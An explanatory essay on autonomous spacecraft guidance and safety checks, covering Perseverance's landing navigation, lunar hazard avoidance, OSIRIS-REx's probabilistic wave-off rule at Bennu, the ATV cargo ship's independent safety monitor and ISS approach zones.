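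One landing is much weaker evidence of reliability. At 95 per cent confidence, it rules out only success rates below 5 per cent. Demonstrating a 99 per cent success rate by flying alone would take 299 landings without a failure. By JPL's own figures, the rover would probably have landed safely without the vision system. The landing also tested only one combination of wind, dust and sunlight, and because the vision system worked, the mission never had to land without it.

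Confidence in the 99 per cent figure therefore has to come mostly from simulation, along with helicopter tests of the vision system, because nobody could rehearse the whole landing on Earth. According to NASA's *Terrain Relative Navigation*, the team simulated thousands of landings. A real landing can show whether the simulations were realistic, so *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* (Way, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) compares the flight data with the predictions. If the models of the parachute, the atmosphere and the engines each match the flight, that supports the 99 per cent figure better than a safe landing alone.

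### Looking for hazards on the way down

Perseverance landed on some small rocks, with large, sharp boulders nearby. The best camera orbiting Mars takes pictures with pixels about 30 cm across, and Johnson told Zierler that this is too coarse to map every rock that could damage a lander. A lander on legs is especially vulnerable, because a rock that fits between the legs can hit the instruments or a propellant tank.

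Alternatively, the lander can look for hazards itself during the last part of the descent. According to Johnson, NASA put more money into this technique after losing Mars Polar Lander in 1999, because engineers were concerned that it had come down on a rock. But in 2023 Johnson said JPL had still not used the technique on any of its missions. Tomita and colleagues credit China's Chang'e-3, which landed on the Moon in 2013, with the first use.

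Johnson considers lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, the ideal sensor for the job because it measures the height of the ground directly. In 2015, *Tech Briefs* described a simple method that Johnson had developed with Amit Mandalia of the Georgia Institute of Technology. It uses a single lidar image taken from a few hundred metres up. After correcting for the viewing angle and smoothing the noise, the software slides a window the size of the lander over the image. The difference between the nearest and farthest points in the window shows how much the ground slopes or drops. A second window, the size of a dangerous rock, detects sharp bumps. The software combines the two results into a hazard score for each possible site and chooses the site with the lowest score. This took 1.3 seconds on a slow 60 MHz flight processor.

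Neither method catches every hazard. Johnson gives the example of a bowl of soft dust, which appears perfectly smooth in lidar data. People have to identify places like that beforehand and keep the lander away from them.

Hazard detection also has to happen late, when the lander has few places left to go. Tomita and colleagues focus on this trade-off, in which a lander gets better information about the terrain as it descends but can see and reach less of it. Perseverance's camera, for example, had a 90° field of view and took pictures 1,024 pixels wide. Pointing straight down from 4,200 m, it would cover ground 8.4 km across at about 8 m per pixel. From 100 m, it would cover only 200 m, but at about 20 cm per pixel.

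The reachable area shrinks even faster than the time left. To move sideways and stop over a new spot, a lander has to speed up for half the time and brake for the other half. If its sideways acceleration is *a* and it has *t* seconds, the farthest it can go is:

distance = a × t² ÷ 4

At 1 m per second squared, a lander that accelerates sideways for half the available time and brakes for the other half can move 400 m in 40 seconds but only 100 m in 20. Fuel and limits on how far the lander can tilt reduce this distance further.

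A simple approach is to head for the best site visible at each moment, which Tomita and colleagues call greedy retargeting. They object that early data are poor. Bumps smaller than a metre are difficult to measure from 1 or 2 km up, so the lander may commit to a site that looks good from a distance and detect the rocks covering it too late to go elsewhere. Their method gives some weight to the safest site seen so far and some to keeping other sites within reach. The computer looks up stored sets of positions and speeds from which the lander can still make a soft landing, and rejects any move that would leave it without a reachable site. In simulations, this gave a better chance of landing safely than the greedy method, and a moderate weight on backup sites was enough to achieve this without using much extra fuel. The method has not yet flown, and it addresses only uncertainty about terrain,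 not engine failures or faulty sensors.

Recent Moon landers have used both maps and hazard detection. China's Chang'e-6, which landed on the far side in June 2024, first used a camera to find a fairly safe area. It then hovered about 100 m up, scanned the ground with a laser, and used the scan to choose its final landing spot. Hovering gives a lander time to inspect the ground closely but uses extra fuel. Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost matched images with a map, avoided hazards on its own and landed upright within 100 m of its target in March 2025.

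Japan's SLIM lander navigated its January 2024 descent by matching craters with a stored map. At an altitude of 50 m, where it was due to start avoiding obstacles, it was within about 10 m of its intended position. Then one of its two main engines lost most of its thrust. SLIM drifted, landed about 55 m from its target and ended up on its nose.

The lighting near the lunar south pole makes landing there harder. Intuitive Machines' lander Athena landed there in March 2025 and ended up on its side in a crater. The company blamed noisy altimeter readings, long shadows, and craters that looked different from those in its reference images. Two years earlier, Johnson had called the lighting at the pole "horrible" for cameras and suggested that a lander arriving from the night side would need lidar, which supplies its own light.

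## How OSIRIS-REx decided whether to touch the asteroid

OSIRIS-REx's designers originally planned to steer its descent to Bennu with its lidar. The software would have taken two range measurements, used them to work out how far the spacecraft had strayed from its planned path, and adjusted the remaining burns. This was accurate enough to touch down within 25 m of a chosen point, but the best site the team could find, Nightingale, was only about 8 m across and had large boulders around it. The lidar measured distance well but could not directly show how far the spacecraft was off to one side.

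The team therefore switched to Natural Feature Tracking (NFT), a form of terrain-relative navigation. Burns and Lauretta explain that engineers had added NFT late in development because the lidar was behind schedule. Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues report in *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG* that the onboard processor could not run both systems at once, so OSIRIS-REx descended without measuring its height directly. They recommend that future missions use images and lidar together.

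### From orbit to free fall

The descent began in an orbit about 1 km from Bennu's centre. The heights in the table come from *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, by Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, and the times come from the OSIRIS-REx mission's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020).

| Planned time before contact | Height above the site | Event |
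|---|---|---|
| 4 h 21 min | In orbit | Burn to leave orbit |
| 2 h 56 min | | Camera starts taking images for NFT |
| 23 min | | NFT predicts the spacecraft's position and speed at Checkpoint and adjusts the next two burns |
| 22 min | 125 m | Checkpoint burn, 66 seconds |
| 11 min | 50 m | Matchpoint burn, 10 seconds |
| 50 s | 5 m | Hazard check |
| 0 | 0 | Contact at 10 cm per second |

The spacecraft was on a passively safe path until the Checkpoint burn, which turned it down towards the surface.

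The Matchpoint burn slowed the descent and matched the spacecraft's sideways speed to that of the rotating ground, so that the spacecraft would not tip over when it touched. The spacecraft then fell freely. A fall of 50 m in 11 minutes averages about 7.6 cm per second. To arrive at 10 cm per second, the spacecraft would have had to start at about 5 cm per second and gain the rest from Bennu's gravity, which is more than 100,000 times weaker than Earth's.

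The spacecraft had to keep its sampling arm pointed at the site during both burns, so it fired its thrusters along each of its three axes, one after another, instead of turning to aim a single burn. This was slightly less accurate, partly because each firing set the propellant sloshing before the next. But it made onboard corrections simple, because the software only had to change the size of each firing. Engineers could also check the spacecraft's orientation in advance, since it didn't depend on the correction from NFT.

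There was no steering after Matchpoint. Perseverance could divert to better ground, but OSIRIS-REx could only keep falling or leave.

### Matching images with rendered terrain

NFT used a catalogue of distinctive patches of ground, each stored as a small three-dimensional model. For each image, the software rendered the patches as they should look from the spacecraft's estimated position, then found where each rendering best matched the image. An offset between the matched and predicted locations indicated an error in the estimate, and a Kalman filter used these offsets to correct the estimated position and velocity.

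Perseverance's system compared its images with a map made from photographs, so its designers had to limit the Sun's height at landing. Rendering reduces the dependence on old photographs because software can draw shadows for the Sun's actual direction, but it requires an accurate model of the shape of every patch.

Getzandanner and colleagues report that these models needed millimetre-scale detail near the surface, mainly to predict when the spacecraft would touch. NFT's camera had a 44° field of view and took images 2,592 pixels across, so one pixel covered about 4 cm of ground from 125 m but only 1.6 mm from 5 m. Lidar data might have made such detailed models unnecessary. To get images for the models, the team flew the spacecraft over Nightingale three times, at 1 km, 620 m and then 250 m. They also built a model of the site from laser scans made earlier in the mission. *The Use of Digital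 Terrain Models for Natural Feature Tracking* (2022) describes this laser-based model as the basis for predicting the time and place of contact.

### Correcting the burns

Berry and colleagues expected the spacecraft to reach Checkpoint as much as 50 m from its planned position (3σ), mostly along its direction of travel. They expected NFT to estimate the actual position to within 2.1 m and the velocity to within 2.9 mm per second, also at 3σ. The software could therefore measure and remove most of the 50 m error.

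It did so with what Getzandanner and colleagues call a linear guidance scheme. In such a scheme, the correction is proportional to the deviation from the plan:

change in burn = K × (predicted state − planned state)

Here the state is the spacecraft's position and velocity, and K is a table of numbers engineers can calculate beforehand. As a rough example that ignores gravity and rotation, suppose the spacecraft is heading 10 m to one side of the target. Adding 1.5 cm per second of sideways velocity at Checkpoint would remove the 10 m by Matchpoint, 11 minutes later. But the Matchpoint burn would then have to cancel that velocity, or the spacecraft would touch the ground moving sideways. NFT therefore adjusted both burns.

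The corrections could not remove all error. A velocity error of 2.9 mm per second grows to 3.8 m over the last 22 minutes, and the thrusters added errors of their own. In simulations of a descent to Nightingale, the contact point varied by up to 8.1 m (3σ), about twice the radius of the clear ground, so the team could not guarantee that the spacecraft would touch a safe spot.

### The wave-off rule

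Berry and colleagues estimated that NFT's final prediction of the contact point would be good to 1.27 m (3σ), more than six times as accurate as the spacecraft's steering. The spacecraft could therefore start down towards a site smaller than its steering error, provided that it backed away whenever NFT predicted a bad contact point. The team put the chance of such a wave-off at Nightingale below 8 per cent.

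OSIRIS-REx already had a simpler rule, which was to wave off if NFT predicted contact more than a set distance from the centre of the site. The designers meant this to protect against a major failure that sent the spacecraft far off course. At Nightingale, a circle small enough to exclude every boulder would also have excluded a lot of safe ground. The distance check also ignored the uncertainty in the prediction.

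Landing beside a boulder posed more danger than landing on one. Engineers calculated that the spacecraft, standing on the end of its 3 m arm, could tip by up to 25° before it backed away. The largest boulder near the site, which the team called Mt. Doom, stood about 7.5 m above the lowest ground in the crater. If the spacecraft left at a 25° angle, it would move about 3.5 m sideways while rising that far. The hazard map therefore marked the places where contact could lead to a collision during tipping or departure, even if the ground there was smooth.

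The new check worked as follows. At 5 m above the surface, the software took NFT's latest prediction of the contact point and its covariance. Together these describe a bell-shaped probability distribution spread over the ground, highest at the predicted point. The software then added up the part of that distribution lying on unsafe ground:

probability of unsafe contact = sum over all unsafe cells of (probability density in the cell × area of the cell)

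If the total exceeded a threshold, the spacecraft would fire its back-away burn immediately. Otherwise it would go on to touch the surface. Engineers derived the threshold from a limit on the overall risk at the site. In the 2020 design, the back-away burn would change the spacecraft's velocity by 70 cm per second, enough to escape Bennu's gravity even after the worst contact the team had considered.

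NASASpaceflight's *TAG, you’re it; OSIRIS-REx collects sample at asteroid Bennu* (2020) mentions an automatic abort if NFT found the spacecraft off course, in addition to the hazard check.

### A simplified example

A simplified case shows how the calculation behaves. Suppose that the ground is safe on one side of a straight line and unsafe everywhere on the other, and that the prediction is equally uncertain in every direction. Taking the 1.27 m estimate as three standard deviations gives σ = 0.42 m. The probability of unsafe contact then depends only on how far the predicted point is from the line:

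probability = Φ(−distance ÷ σ)

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the flight.

| Predicted distance from the hazard edge | Probability of unsafe contact, σ = 0.42 m | Probability of unsafe contact, σ = 0.84 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 m | 28% | 38% |
| 0.5 m | 12% | 28% |
| 0.75 m | 4% | 19% |
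| 1 m | 0.9% | 12% |

With a hypothetical threshold of 5 per cent, the spacecraft would wave off if the predicted point were within about 0.7 m of the edge. If the prediction were twice as uncertain, that distance would increase to 1.4 m. Unlike a fixed distance limit, the rule becomes more cautious as the navigation gets worse.

However, this works only if the covariance is right, so a navigation filter that understated its uncertainty was more dangerous than one that reported a large uncertainty. If the software used a σ of 0.42 m when the true value was 0.84 m, it would calculate a risk of 0.9 per cent at 1 m from the edge and continue, although the true risk was 12 per cent.

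The check could also let the spacecraft touch down on a very small hazard. In the same example, the probability of touching an unsafe patch 20 cm square, centred on the predicted point, would be only about 3.5 per cent, so with a 5 per cent threshold the descent would continue. Berry and colleagues' hazard maps include such patches and count them as part of the remaining risk.

Engineers made the hazard map from the same terrain models that NFT used to find the spacecraft's position. If the whole site was slightly misplaced in those models, the predicted contact point and the marked hazards would be off by the same amount, so the distance between them would still be right. A boulder missing from the models would have been more serious.

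A wave-off also carried risk. Getzandanner and colleagues warn that thruster exhaust from a burn at 5 m could have disturbed Nightingale and forced the team to use the backup site. A very strict threshold would therefore have risked spoiling the best site as well as wasting an attempt.

### Contact

On 20 October 2020, after two rehearsals earlier that year, the spacecraft descended to 5 m above the surface, where NFT put the probability of unsafe contact at 0 per cent, so the rule did not stop the descent. Berry and colleagues had expected the team to set the final risk threshold just before the attempt, but an estimate of zero would have passed any threshold. The sampler touched Bennu at about 21:49:50 UTC, within 1 m of its target. Confirmation reached Earth at 22:08 UTC, according to NASA's *OSIRIS-REx Tags Asteroid Bennu Videos*.

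The zero is easy to believe. If the target was near the middle of the 8 m clearing, a contact point within 1 m of it was at least 3 m from the nearest edge. In the simplified example, that is about seven standard deviations, which puts the probability of crossing the edge below one in a trillion. At that distance, almost all the remaining risk comes from errors that the calculation doesn't account for.

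Norman, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking*, found that the spacecraft touched down 3.5 cm and 1.4 seconds from NFT's prediction. At 10 cm per second, the timing error corresponds to 14 cm of height. Every feature in the catalogue had matched the images with a score well above the minimum. If the standard deviation had been 0.42 m in each direction, as estimated before flight, an error of 3.5 cm or less would have occurred about once in 290 attempts. The estimate, which Berry and colleagues had called conservative, was therefore probably too pessimistic. As with Perseverance's landing, though, one success is not enough to establish how reliable the system is.

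### What the hazard map left out

The map showed the shape of the ground but not its strength. Walsh, Ballouz and colleagues (2022), in *Near-zero cohesion and loose packing of Bennu’s near subsurface*, used the spacecraft's accelerometers to work out what happened when the 32 cm wide sampler disc pressed into Bennu. In the first second, before the sampler released its gas, the ground pushed back with at most 10 to 15 newtons, about the weight of 1 to 1.5 kg on Earth. In their simulations, tightly packed ground pushed back with more than 60 newtons. They concluded that the near-surface material had almost nothing holding it together and was only about half as dense as Bennu as a whole.

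*Mobilization of Unconsolidated Granular Material on Asteroid (101955) Bennu by Spacecraft Interaction* (Bierhaus, Songer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sampler released its nitrogen about 1 second after contact and that the back-away burn began at 6.1 seconds. The spacecraft was still sinking at that point. The thrusters stopped it about 1.9 seconds later, with the sampler nearly half a metre below the original surface, although the designers might have expected the ground to stop it.

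Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the burn's strength. The burn ended 31.6 seconds after contact, when the sampler was 3.6 m above the original surface. The sampler had risen about 4.1 m from its deepest point in the last 23.6 seconds. If the acceleration was steady, it was about 1.5 cm per second squared, and the spacecraft was moving at about 35 cm per second when the burn ended. That suggests a burn close to the 40 cm per second that the team had used in its April rehearsal, and well below the 70 cm per second in the earlier design. At the same acceleration, a wave-off at 5 m would have stopped the descent in about 7 seconds, after another 35 cm of falling, with the spacecraft still well above the surface.

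Sinking did no harm and probably helped to push material into the sampler. But the hazard check would have given the same 0 per cent for firm or almost fluid ground, because it tested only where the spacecraft would touch. Nothing on board could measure the strength of the surface from 5 m up. The team protected the spacecraft against unexpected ground by keeping the contact short and following it with a burn that had power to spare.

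The rule also gave no indication of whether the attempt would collect enough material, or keep it. Two days after contact, images showed a well-filled sampler with a rock wedged in its flap, and particles escaping each time the arm moved. The planned mass measurement involved spinning the spacecraft with the arm extended, which would have shaken out more material, so the team skipped it and stowed the sampler early. A second attempt was also unattractive because nobody had tested how the sampler would behave with a jammed flap. The capsule landed in Utah in September 2023 with 121.6 g, about twice the 60 g the mission required.

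### Apophis and Kamoʻoalewa

After dropping off the capsule, the spacecraft began a new mission as OSIRIS-APEX. It will reach Apophis soon after the asteroid passes about 31,000 km from Earth in April 2029. It no longer has a sampler, but the team plans to bring it close to the surface and use its thrusters to disturb the ground. Bierhaus and colleagues argue that this can reveal how a surface behaves, which Bennu's hazard map did not show, without the risk of touching it.

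*Opportunities for Greater Autonomy for OSIRIS-APEX Spacecraft Operations at Apophis* (Moreau, Adam and colleagues, 2025) describes plans to use Natural Feature Tracking (NFT) for most of the mission, rather than only for a single four-hour descent. At Bennu, people on the ground updated the spacecraft's predicted path in a cycle that took about 24 hours. At Apophis, the spacecraft would update its own position every two or three hours and point its instruments accordingly. In a simulated mapping phase, the spacecraft covered 82 per cent of the surface this way, compared with 42 per cent when the ground team sent two updates a week. From 10 to 15 km away, surface features would be too small to use, so NFT would match the outline and shading of the whole asteroid instead.

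The team also plans to remove an automatic escape rule that makes the spacecraft burn towards the Sun when it enters safe mode. Its thrusters may fire briefly in safe mode to stop it turning, and at Bennu this could have changed its speed by 1 or 2 cm per second. In the worst case, that was enough to make it hit the asteroid within 12 hours, while the ground team might have needed 24 hours to find out. The rule was meant to prevent this by carrying the spacecraft away from Bennu. OSIRIS-REx never had to make the burn there, but planners had to prepare a way back for every phase of the mission.

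Moreau and colleagues consider the rule no longer worth that effort. They put the chance of a dangerous safe-mode event at less than 1 per cent over the Bennu campaign, and the spacecraft had entered safe mode only once since launch in 2016. APEX also has only about two-thirds of the money available for the equivalent work at Bennu. Their argument is reasonable for a spacecraft that has already completed its main mission. However, the 1 per cent figure comes from Bennu, and they describe Apophis as arguably the harder target, with weaker gravity, an irregular shape and a wobbling rotation. The team is still studying how fault protection should work when NFT controls where the spacecraft points. Any close descent would also need a new hazard map, since the one used in 2020 covered only Nightingale.

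China's Tianwen-2 launched in May 2025 to collect a sample from the asteroid Kamoʻoalewa. Observations before launch suggested that the asteroid is between 40 and 100 m across and rotates about once every 28 minutes. If it is 60 m across, its equator moves at about 11 cm per second, and a spacecraft staying above one spot there needs a steady inward acceleration of about 0.4 mm per second squared. That is nearly six times the pull of gravity at Bennu's surface, and Kamoʻoalewa's own gravity is probably weaker still. The spacecraft would therefore have to keep thrusting towards the surface to reach the equator, and would drift away if its engines stopped, whereas OSIRIS-REx was falling towards Nightingale and would have hit the ground. Chinese plans included sampling while hovering, a brief touch, and anchoring to the surface. A single check at a fixed height would suit the brief touch best,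 because a spacecraft that hovers or anchors has to keep checking that it is safe to stay.

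## How Europe's cargo ship could overrule its own autopilot

OSIRIS-REx checked once, 5 m above the ground, whether it was safe to continue. Europe's cargo ship, the ATV, had to keep checking all the way in to the space station, because a collision could have endangered the crew. According to ESA's *Safety and autonomy make the ATV unique* (2005), it had to be able to dock after any single failure and remain safe after any two.

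The main computer consisted of three identical machines that checked one another, so two could carry on if one broke down. But all three ran the same software, so an error in it could have caused them all to produce the same wrong answer.

Two monitors checked the main computer's flying. In ESA's *ATV* (2010), Jean-François Clervoy, an astronaut who advised the programme, compares the main computer to an aircraft's captain and the first monitor to a co-pilot who checks the line of approach. The main computer and first monitor ran partly on the same hardware, so ESA added a second monitor to check them both, like a flying instructor sitting behind the captain and co-pilot. This second monitor, the Monitoring and Safing Unit (MSU), was a pair of computers.

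### The approach corridor

Over the last 250 m, the main computer steered using the videometer, a camera that flashes a laser at reflectors on the back of Zvezda, the station's Russian service module. From the pattern of bright spots in the image, it worked out the distance and direction to the station and, within 20 m, the station's orientation. The first monitor, Flight Control Monitoring, used a different instrument, the telegoniometer, which works much like a radar but measures distance and direction with laser pulses.

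In *Atv Jules Verne*, an account of the first ATV's flight, De Pasquale writes that Flight Control Monitoring checked whether the ship was inside its approach corridor and closing at the speed planned for that distance. ESA depicts the corridor as a funnel that narrows towards the docking port. De Pasquale gives its angle for the final approach as 4°. If that is measured from the centre line, the ship could be 17 m to one side at a distance of 250 m, but only 1.4 m at 20 m. A looser limit of 7.5° applied before the ship left its hold point at 250 m.

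In flight, the ship stayed within 0.5° of the centre line at that hold point. By 12 m, it was less than 10 cm off to the side, closing at less than 7 cm per second and moving sideways at less than 4 mm per second, all of which already met the docking requirements.

The corridor was therefore about eight times as wide as the ship needed. If 0.5° is a 3σ error, the 4° limit is 24 standard deviations from the centre, so ordinary steering errors would practically never have set off an alarm. This margin allowed the ATV's monitors to use fixed limits, whereas OSIRIS-REx had no such margin and needed a rule based on probability.

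Farther out, both the main computer and Flight Control Monitoring used satellite navigation receivers on the ship and on the station, but processed the data differently. The main computer combined the receivers' raw signals in a Kalman filter. Flight Control Monitoring subtracted one receiver's computed position from the other's and added the thrust that the accelerometers measured. This gave a position accurate to about 8 m and let it keep tracking position through short gaps in the signal.

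The MSU's checks also ran throughout the approach, according to ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006). It would make sense for the MSU's limits to be wider than Flight Control Monitoring's, so that the milder response normally came first.

### Escape and collision avoidance

That milder response was the escape manoeuvre, in which the normal guidance system flew the ship away from the station. It was meant for when the approach had gone wrong but the main computer and its thrusters still worked. If they didn't, the MSU had to fly the ship away itself in a collision avoidance manoeuvre.

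| | Escape | Collision avoidance manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Flown by | Main computer | MSU |
| Thrusters | Normal set | Separate set |
| Change in velocity | About 3.3 m/s | About 5.5 m/s |
| Condition afterwards | Normal control; the ship can try again | Survival mode, pointing at the Sun |

The burn sizes come from De Pasquale's account of tests in March 2008, before the first docking. The escape figure comes from a trial burn that the team treated as representative. That burn was within about 1 per cent of the commanded size and 0.26° of the commanded direction.

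### How the takeover worked

The MSU's software ran in 100-millisecond cycles. When it took over, it first isolated the normal control system so that a faulty main computer could not keep firing its own thrusters against the ones the MSU was using. Because of this isolation, controllers on the ground lost the normal guidance data during the manoeuvre and had to estimate the size of the burn by other means.

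Next, the MSU turned the ship and fired its own thrusters. The textbook *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft* defines a collision avoidance manoeuvre as a fixed burn that takes the approaching craft safely away under all approach conditions. Because the burn was fixed, the MSU never had to plan a route. *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation*, by Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues, describes the MSU's software as having navigation and control but no guidance, which is the part of an autopilot that works out where to go.

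The burn pushed the ship backwards, against its direction of travel around the Earth. This moved it directly away from the station, because the ATV approached from behind, but it also put the ship into a lower and faster orbit. The standard equations for motion near an orbiting object, which the ATV's own guidance also used, show what follows. For a short backward burn of size *v* next to the station:

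distance ahead of the station = 3vt − (4v ÷ n) × sin(nt)

distance below the station = (2v ÷ n) × (1 − cos(nt))

Here *t* is the time since the burn and *n* is 2π divided by the time the station takes to orbit the Earth, about 91 minutes in 2008. With *v* at 5.5 m per second, the ship falls back for about 10 minutes, until it is 2.3 km behind the station and 2.4 km below it. It then catches up and passes nearly 7 km beneath the station at 18 or 19 minutes. After a full orbit it is back at the station's height but 90 km ahead, and the gap grows by 90 km on each further orbit. The path is therefore passively safe, at least until the slight drag of the upper atmosphere has changed the two orbits.

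The thrusters could stop the ship quickly. The test burn lasted 200 seconds, which implies an average acceleration of 2.75 cm per second squared. At that rate, a ship closing at 7 cm per second stops within 3 seconds and about 9 cm. Turning could take much longer. The ship needed almost 75 seconds to turn and steady itself in the test, and at 7 cm per second it would have moved 5 m in that time. A ship on final approach is already aligned with its direction of travel, so it should need a smaller turn.

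Finally, the MSU pointed the ship at the Sun so its solar panels would generate enough power, and the ship stayed in survival mode until controllers recovered it. Camussy (2009), in *The ATV Programme "Jules Verne"*, says this mode had zero fault tolerance, so a takeover left the station safe but the ship without the redundancy central to its design.

### When a fixed burn would be dangerous

The fixed burn was designed for a ship behind the station and facing it, which would no longer be the case if docking was only partly completed. The station switched off its orientation control at first contact, to avoid straining the docking mechanism, and switched it on again only once docking had succeeded. If the mechanism caught the ship's probe but could not lock it in place, the two craft would drift round together. Bergez, Mongrard and colleagues calculated in *ATV Separation and Departure Strategy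 from Uncontrolled International Space Station* that the two craft could be facing in almost any direction within 20 minutes.

A backward burn might then push the ship into the station. The designers therefore blocked the crew's other emergency commands in this situation and stored on board a special departure plan that the crew could start. Explosive devices would cut the ship free, leaving the probe behind in the docking port. The ship would move straight back from the port at 2 m per second, whichever way that was, and drift for 21 minutes. It would then make a second burn of the same size along the orbit, forwards or backwards.

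The second burn was necessary because a ship that leaves sideways, at right angles to the station's orbit, has almost exactly the same orbital period as the station, and their paths cross again half an orbit later. Bergez and colleagues found that with only the first burn, such a ship could hit the station after 45 to 50 minutes. With both burns, in 1,000 simulated departures, it never came back within 1,330 m of the station over the following 24 hours, which satisfied the 1,000 m limit.

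So the phrase "safe under all approach conditions" applied only to the approach. The designers found the exception by considering what would happen after contact. If they had missed it, the MSU could have caused a collision while working as specified.

### What separate equipment achieves

The MSU had its own computers, software, batteries, thrusters, and sensors for checking the trajectory. It shared only the ship's structure and propellant with the main system. A power failure that stopped the main computer would not stop the MSU, and a jammed thruster valve in one system would not prevent the other system's thrusters from firing.

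A hypothetical calculation shows why this separation matters. Suppose the main system sends the ship dangerously off course in one approach out of 1,000, and the monitor fails to respond one time in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen in one approach out of a million. If one approach in 100,000 also has a fault that makes both systems fail, the risk rises to about 11 in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared fault, so making the monitor more reliable would barely help.

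Sharing the propellant was a fairly small risk. A burn of 5.5 m/s uses roughly 40 kg with thrusters of this kind, and the first ATV carried nearly 5.9 tonnes, so only a large leak would have left too little. Contaminated propellant, however, could have affected both sets of thrusters.

The videometers and telegoniometers both depended on reflectors on Zvezda to bounce back their lasers. ESA's descriptions of the shared parts leave out these reflectors because they were not on the ship. *ATV GNC flight performance and lessons learned* (2018), a review of all five ATV missions, lists contamination of the reflector pattern among the unforeseen conditions that could have affected performance. De Pasquale mentions no other kind of optical sensor for the final approach, so the MSU probably relied on the telegoniometers too. That would have made it independent of the main computer's sensors, but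 not of those used by Flight Control Monitoring.

Dirt on a reflector would probably cause weak or missing signals, which software can detect. The same error in two systems is more worrying. If engineers had recorded a reflector's position wrongly and given that figure to every computer, all of them could have reported that the ship was well aligned when it was off to one side. The MSU and the rest of the ship's software also came from the same company, EADS Space Transportation, so a misunderstanding about the station or the docking port could have affected both.

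The best protection against this kind of error is a measurement that doesn't depend on the ship's design. The station had a Russian radar system, Kurs, and a video camera that the crew used to follow the approach. On the first flight, De Pasquale's team found that the ship's estimates agreed well with the radar's. The team also noticed that one videometer differed from the other three laser sensors by 0.2°, or about 4 cm at 12 m. The difference was harmless, and the team could detect it only because it had several sensors to compare.

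### Stopping a sound approach

A monitor that can abort an approach may abort a good one by mistake. One of the MSU's two computers was in charge, while the other checked its health and was ready to take over. Once the first ordered a collision avoidance manoeuvre, the second shut itself out so that the two could not interfere. A single computer could therefore send the ship away without the other's agreement. Requiring both to agree would have reduced false alarms, but a failure of either one would then have blocked a manoeuvre that the ship needed.

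A needless takeover would not have endangered the station, but it would have used propellant and left the ship in survival mode with no redundancy. ESA wanted a predicted docking reliability of 99 per cent, so if the MSU had wrongly intervened in just one approach out of 100, it would have used up the whole allowance for failed dockings, leaving none for real faults. Richard Chase, the engineer in charge of ATV safety, acknowledged in 2005 that every added layer of safety makes a spacecraft more complex.

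The fourth ATV had a similar but smaller problem. Beskow reports in *The ESA Automated Transfer Vehicle* that the ship lost a whole propulsion chain during its approach because a thruster's pressure sensor failed. The thrusters themselves may have been fine. The ship was required to be able to dock after one failure, and it switched to another set of thrusters and completed the rendezvous. A mistaken response by the MSU would have been harder to recover from, because it would have ended the approach.

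### Checking 15,000 lines of code

Another argument for a separate monitor is that it can be small. The ATV's computers ran about a million lines of code, half of them in the main computer, while the MSU needed only 15,000. Klaus Ludwig, ESA's software manager for the ATV, said the team kept the MSU's software small on purpose because smaller software can be tested better.

The advantage is greater than the line counts suggest, because each independent yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations to test. A program with 20 such conditions has about a million combinations, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Real conditions are not all independent, so the number grows more slowly in practice, but a full autopilot still has more combinations than anyone can test.

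ESA graded its software for human spaceflight from D, for ground software with no direct effect on the mission, to A, for the last resort that protects the crew. The MSU software was the first that ESA had developed to category A. According to ESA, the developers tested all of it on a computer like the one that would fly and checked the calculations line by line to make sure rounding errors could not build up. A Danish company, Rovsing, ran its own tests at its own site. Engineers also ran stress tests meant only to break the software. The work lasted from 2001 to March 2006.

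The design made testing easier. In each 100-millisecond cycle, every part of the program used the same set of data, and the same inputs always gave the same result, so engineers could reproduce a fault they had seen once in a test. Eric Zekri, who led the MSU's development at ESA, said the tests covered "all possible conditions the software may have to cope with". He can only have meant the conditions engineers had thought of, since nobody can test every possible sequence of sensor readings.

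Bouissou and colleagues report that the MSU's navigation software did contain a numerical instability, a calculation in which small rounding errors grow. The computer used to develop the algorithm had a different precision from the flight computer, so the fault was not found until the last stage of testing. This supports the rule that tests must use hardware like the flight hardware, but software with such strict requirements came close to flying with the fault.

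The developers had also planned to use static analysis, in which a tool examines a program without running it and works out the range of values each quantity could take. Unlike testing, this can prove that certain errors, such as dividing by zero, never occur. But the tool has to overestimate the ranges to avoid missing any errors, so it also warns of errors that cannot happen. It gave so many false alarms on the MSU that the developers abandoned the plan.

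Bouissou and colleagues later tried two newer tools on C versions of the software. One tool, ASTRÉE, found several bugs. After the team corrected these and added some protections and known facts, it checked about 14,000 lines in just over four minutes with no false alarms, where an older tool had left several hundred. Another analysis put the difference between the ship's actual and calculated positions at around 5 per cent, which matters less for a monitor with wide limits than for an autopilot aiming at a docking port. The results show that a program of this size can be checked almost completely. They do not prove that the version flown on the ATV was free of the same errors, because it was written in Ada, which neither tool could read.

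## Approach zones, hold points and human abort commands at the station

Europe's ATV cargo ship, Russia's Progress and the current version of SpaceX's cargo Dragon all dock with the station, which means they fly themselves into contact. Japan's HTV cargo ship, its successor HTV-X (first flown in October 2025), the American Cygnus and the first version of Dragon stop about 10 m below the station, where an astronaut catches them with the robotic arm.

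NASA let its partners design their own approaches to the station, but it set boundaries around the station and conditions for crossing them. Lane (2015), in *From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come*, traces this scheme to the mid-1990s, when Europe and Japan proposed their supply ships. NASA's *Interface Definition Document (IDD) for International Space Station (ISS) Visiting Vehicles (VVs)* (2000) covers newly designed ships but not the Shuttle, Soyuz or Progress.

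### The ellipsoid and the sphere

The outer boundary, the approach ellipsoid, is shaped like a rugby ball. It extends 2 km ahead of and behind the station and 1 km above, below and to either side.

The keep-out sphere lies inside it, and a ship may enter the sphere only along an agreed corridor. The Planetary Society's *International Space Station approach zones* gives the sphere's width as 200 m, but that is almost certainly its radius. The station is about 109 m long, and several ships hold at 250 m, which would put them just outside a sphere of 200 m radius.

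The main rule for the ellipsoid concerns a ship that has lost control. Hotta, Yamanaka and colleagues explain in *H-II Transfer Vehicle Trajectory Planning and Flight Operation Results* that if HTV broke off its approach and then drifted, it had to stay out of the ellipsoid for 24 hours. That would give controllers a day to recover the ship or move the station.

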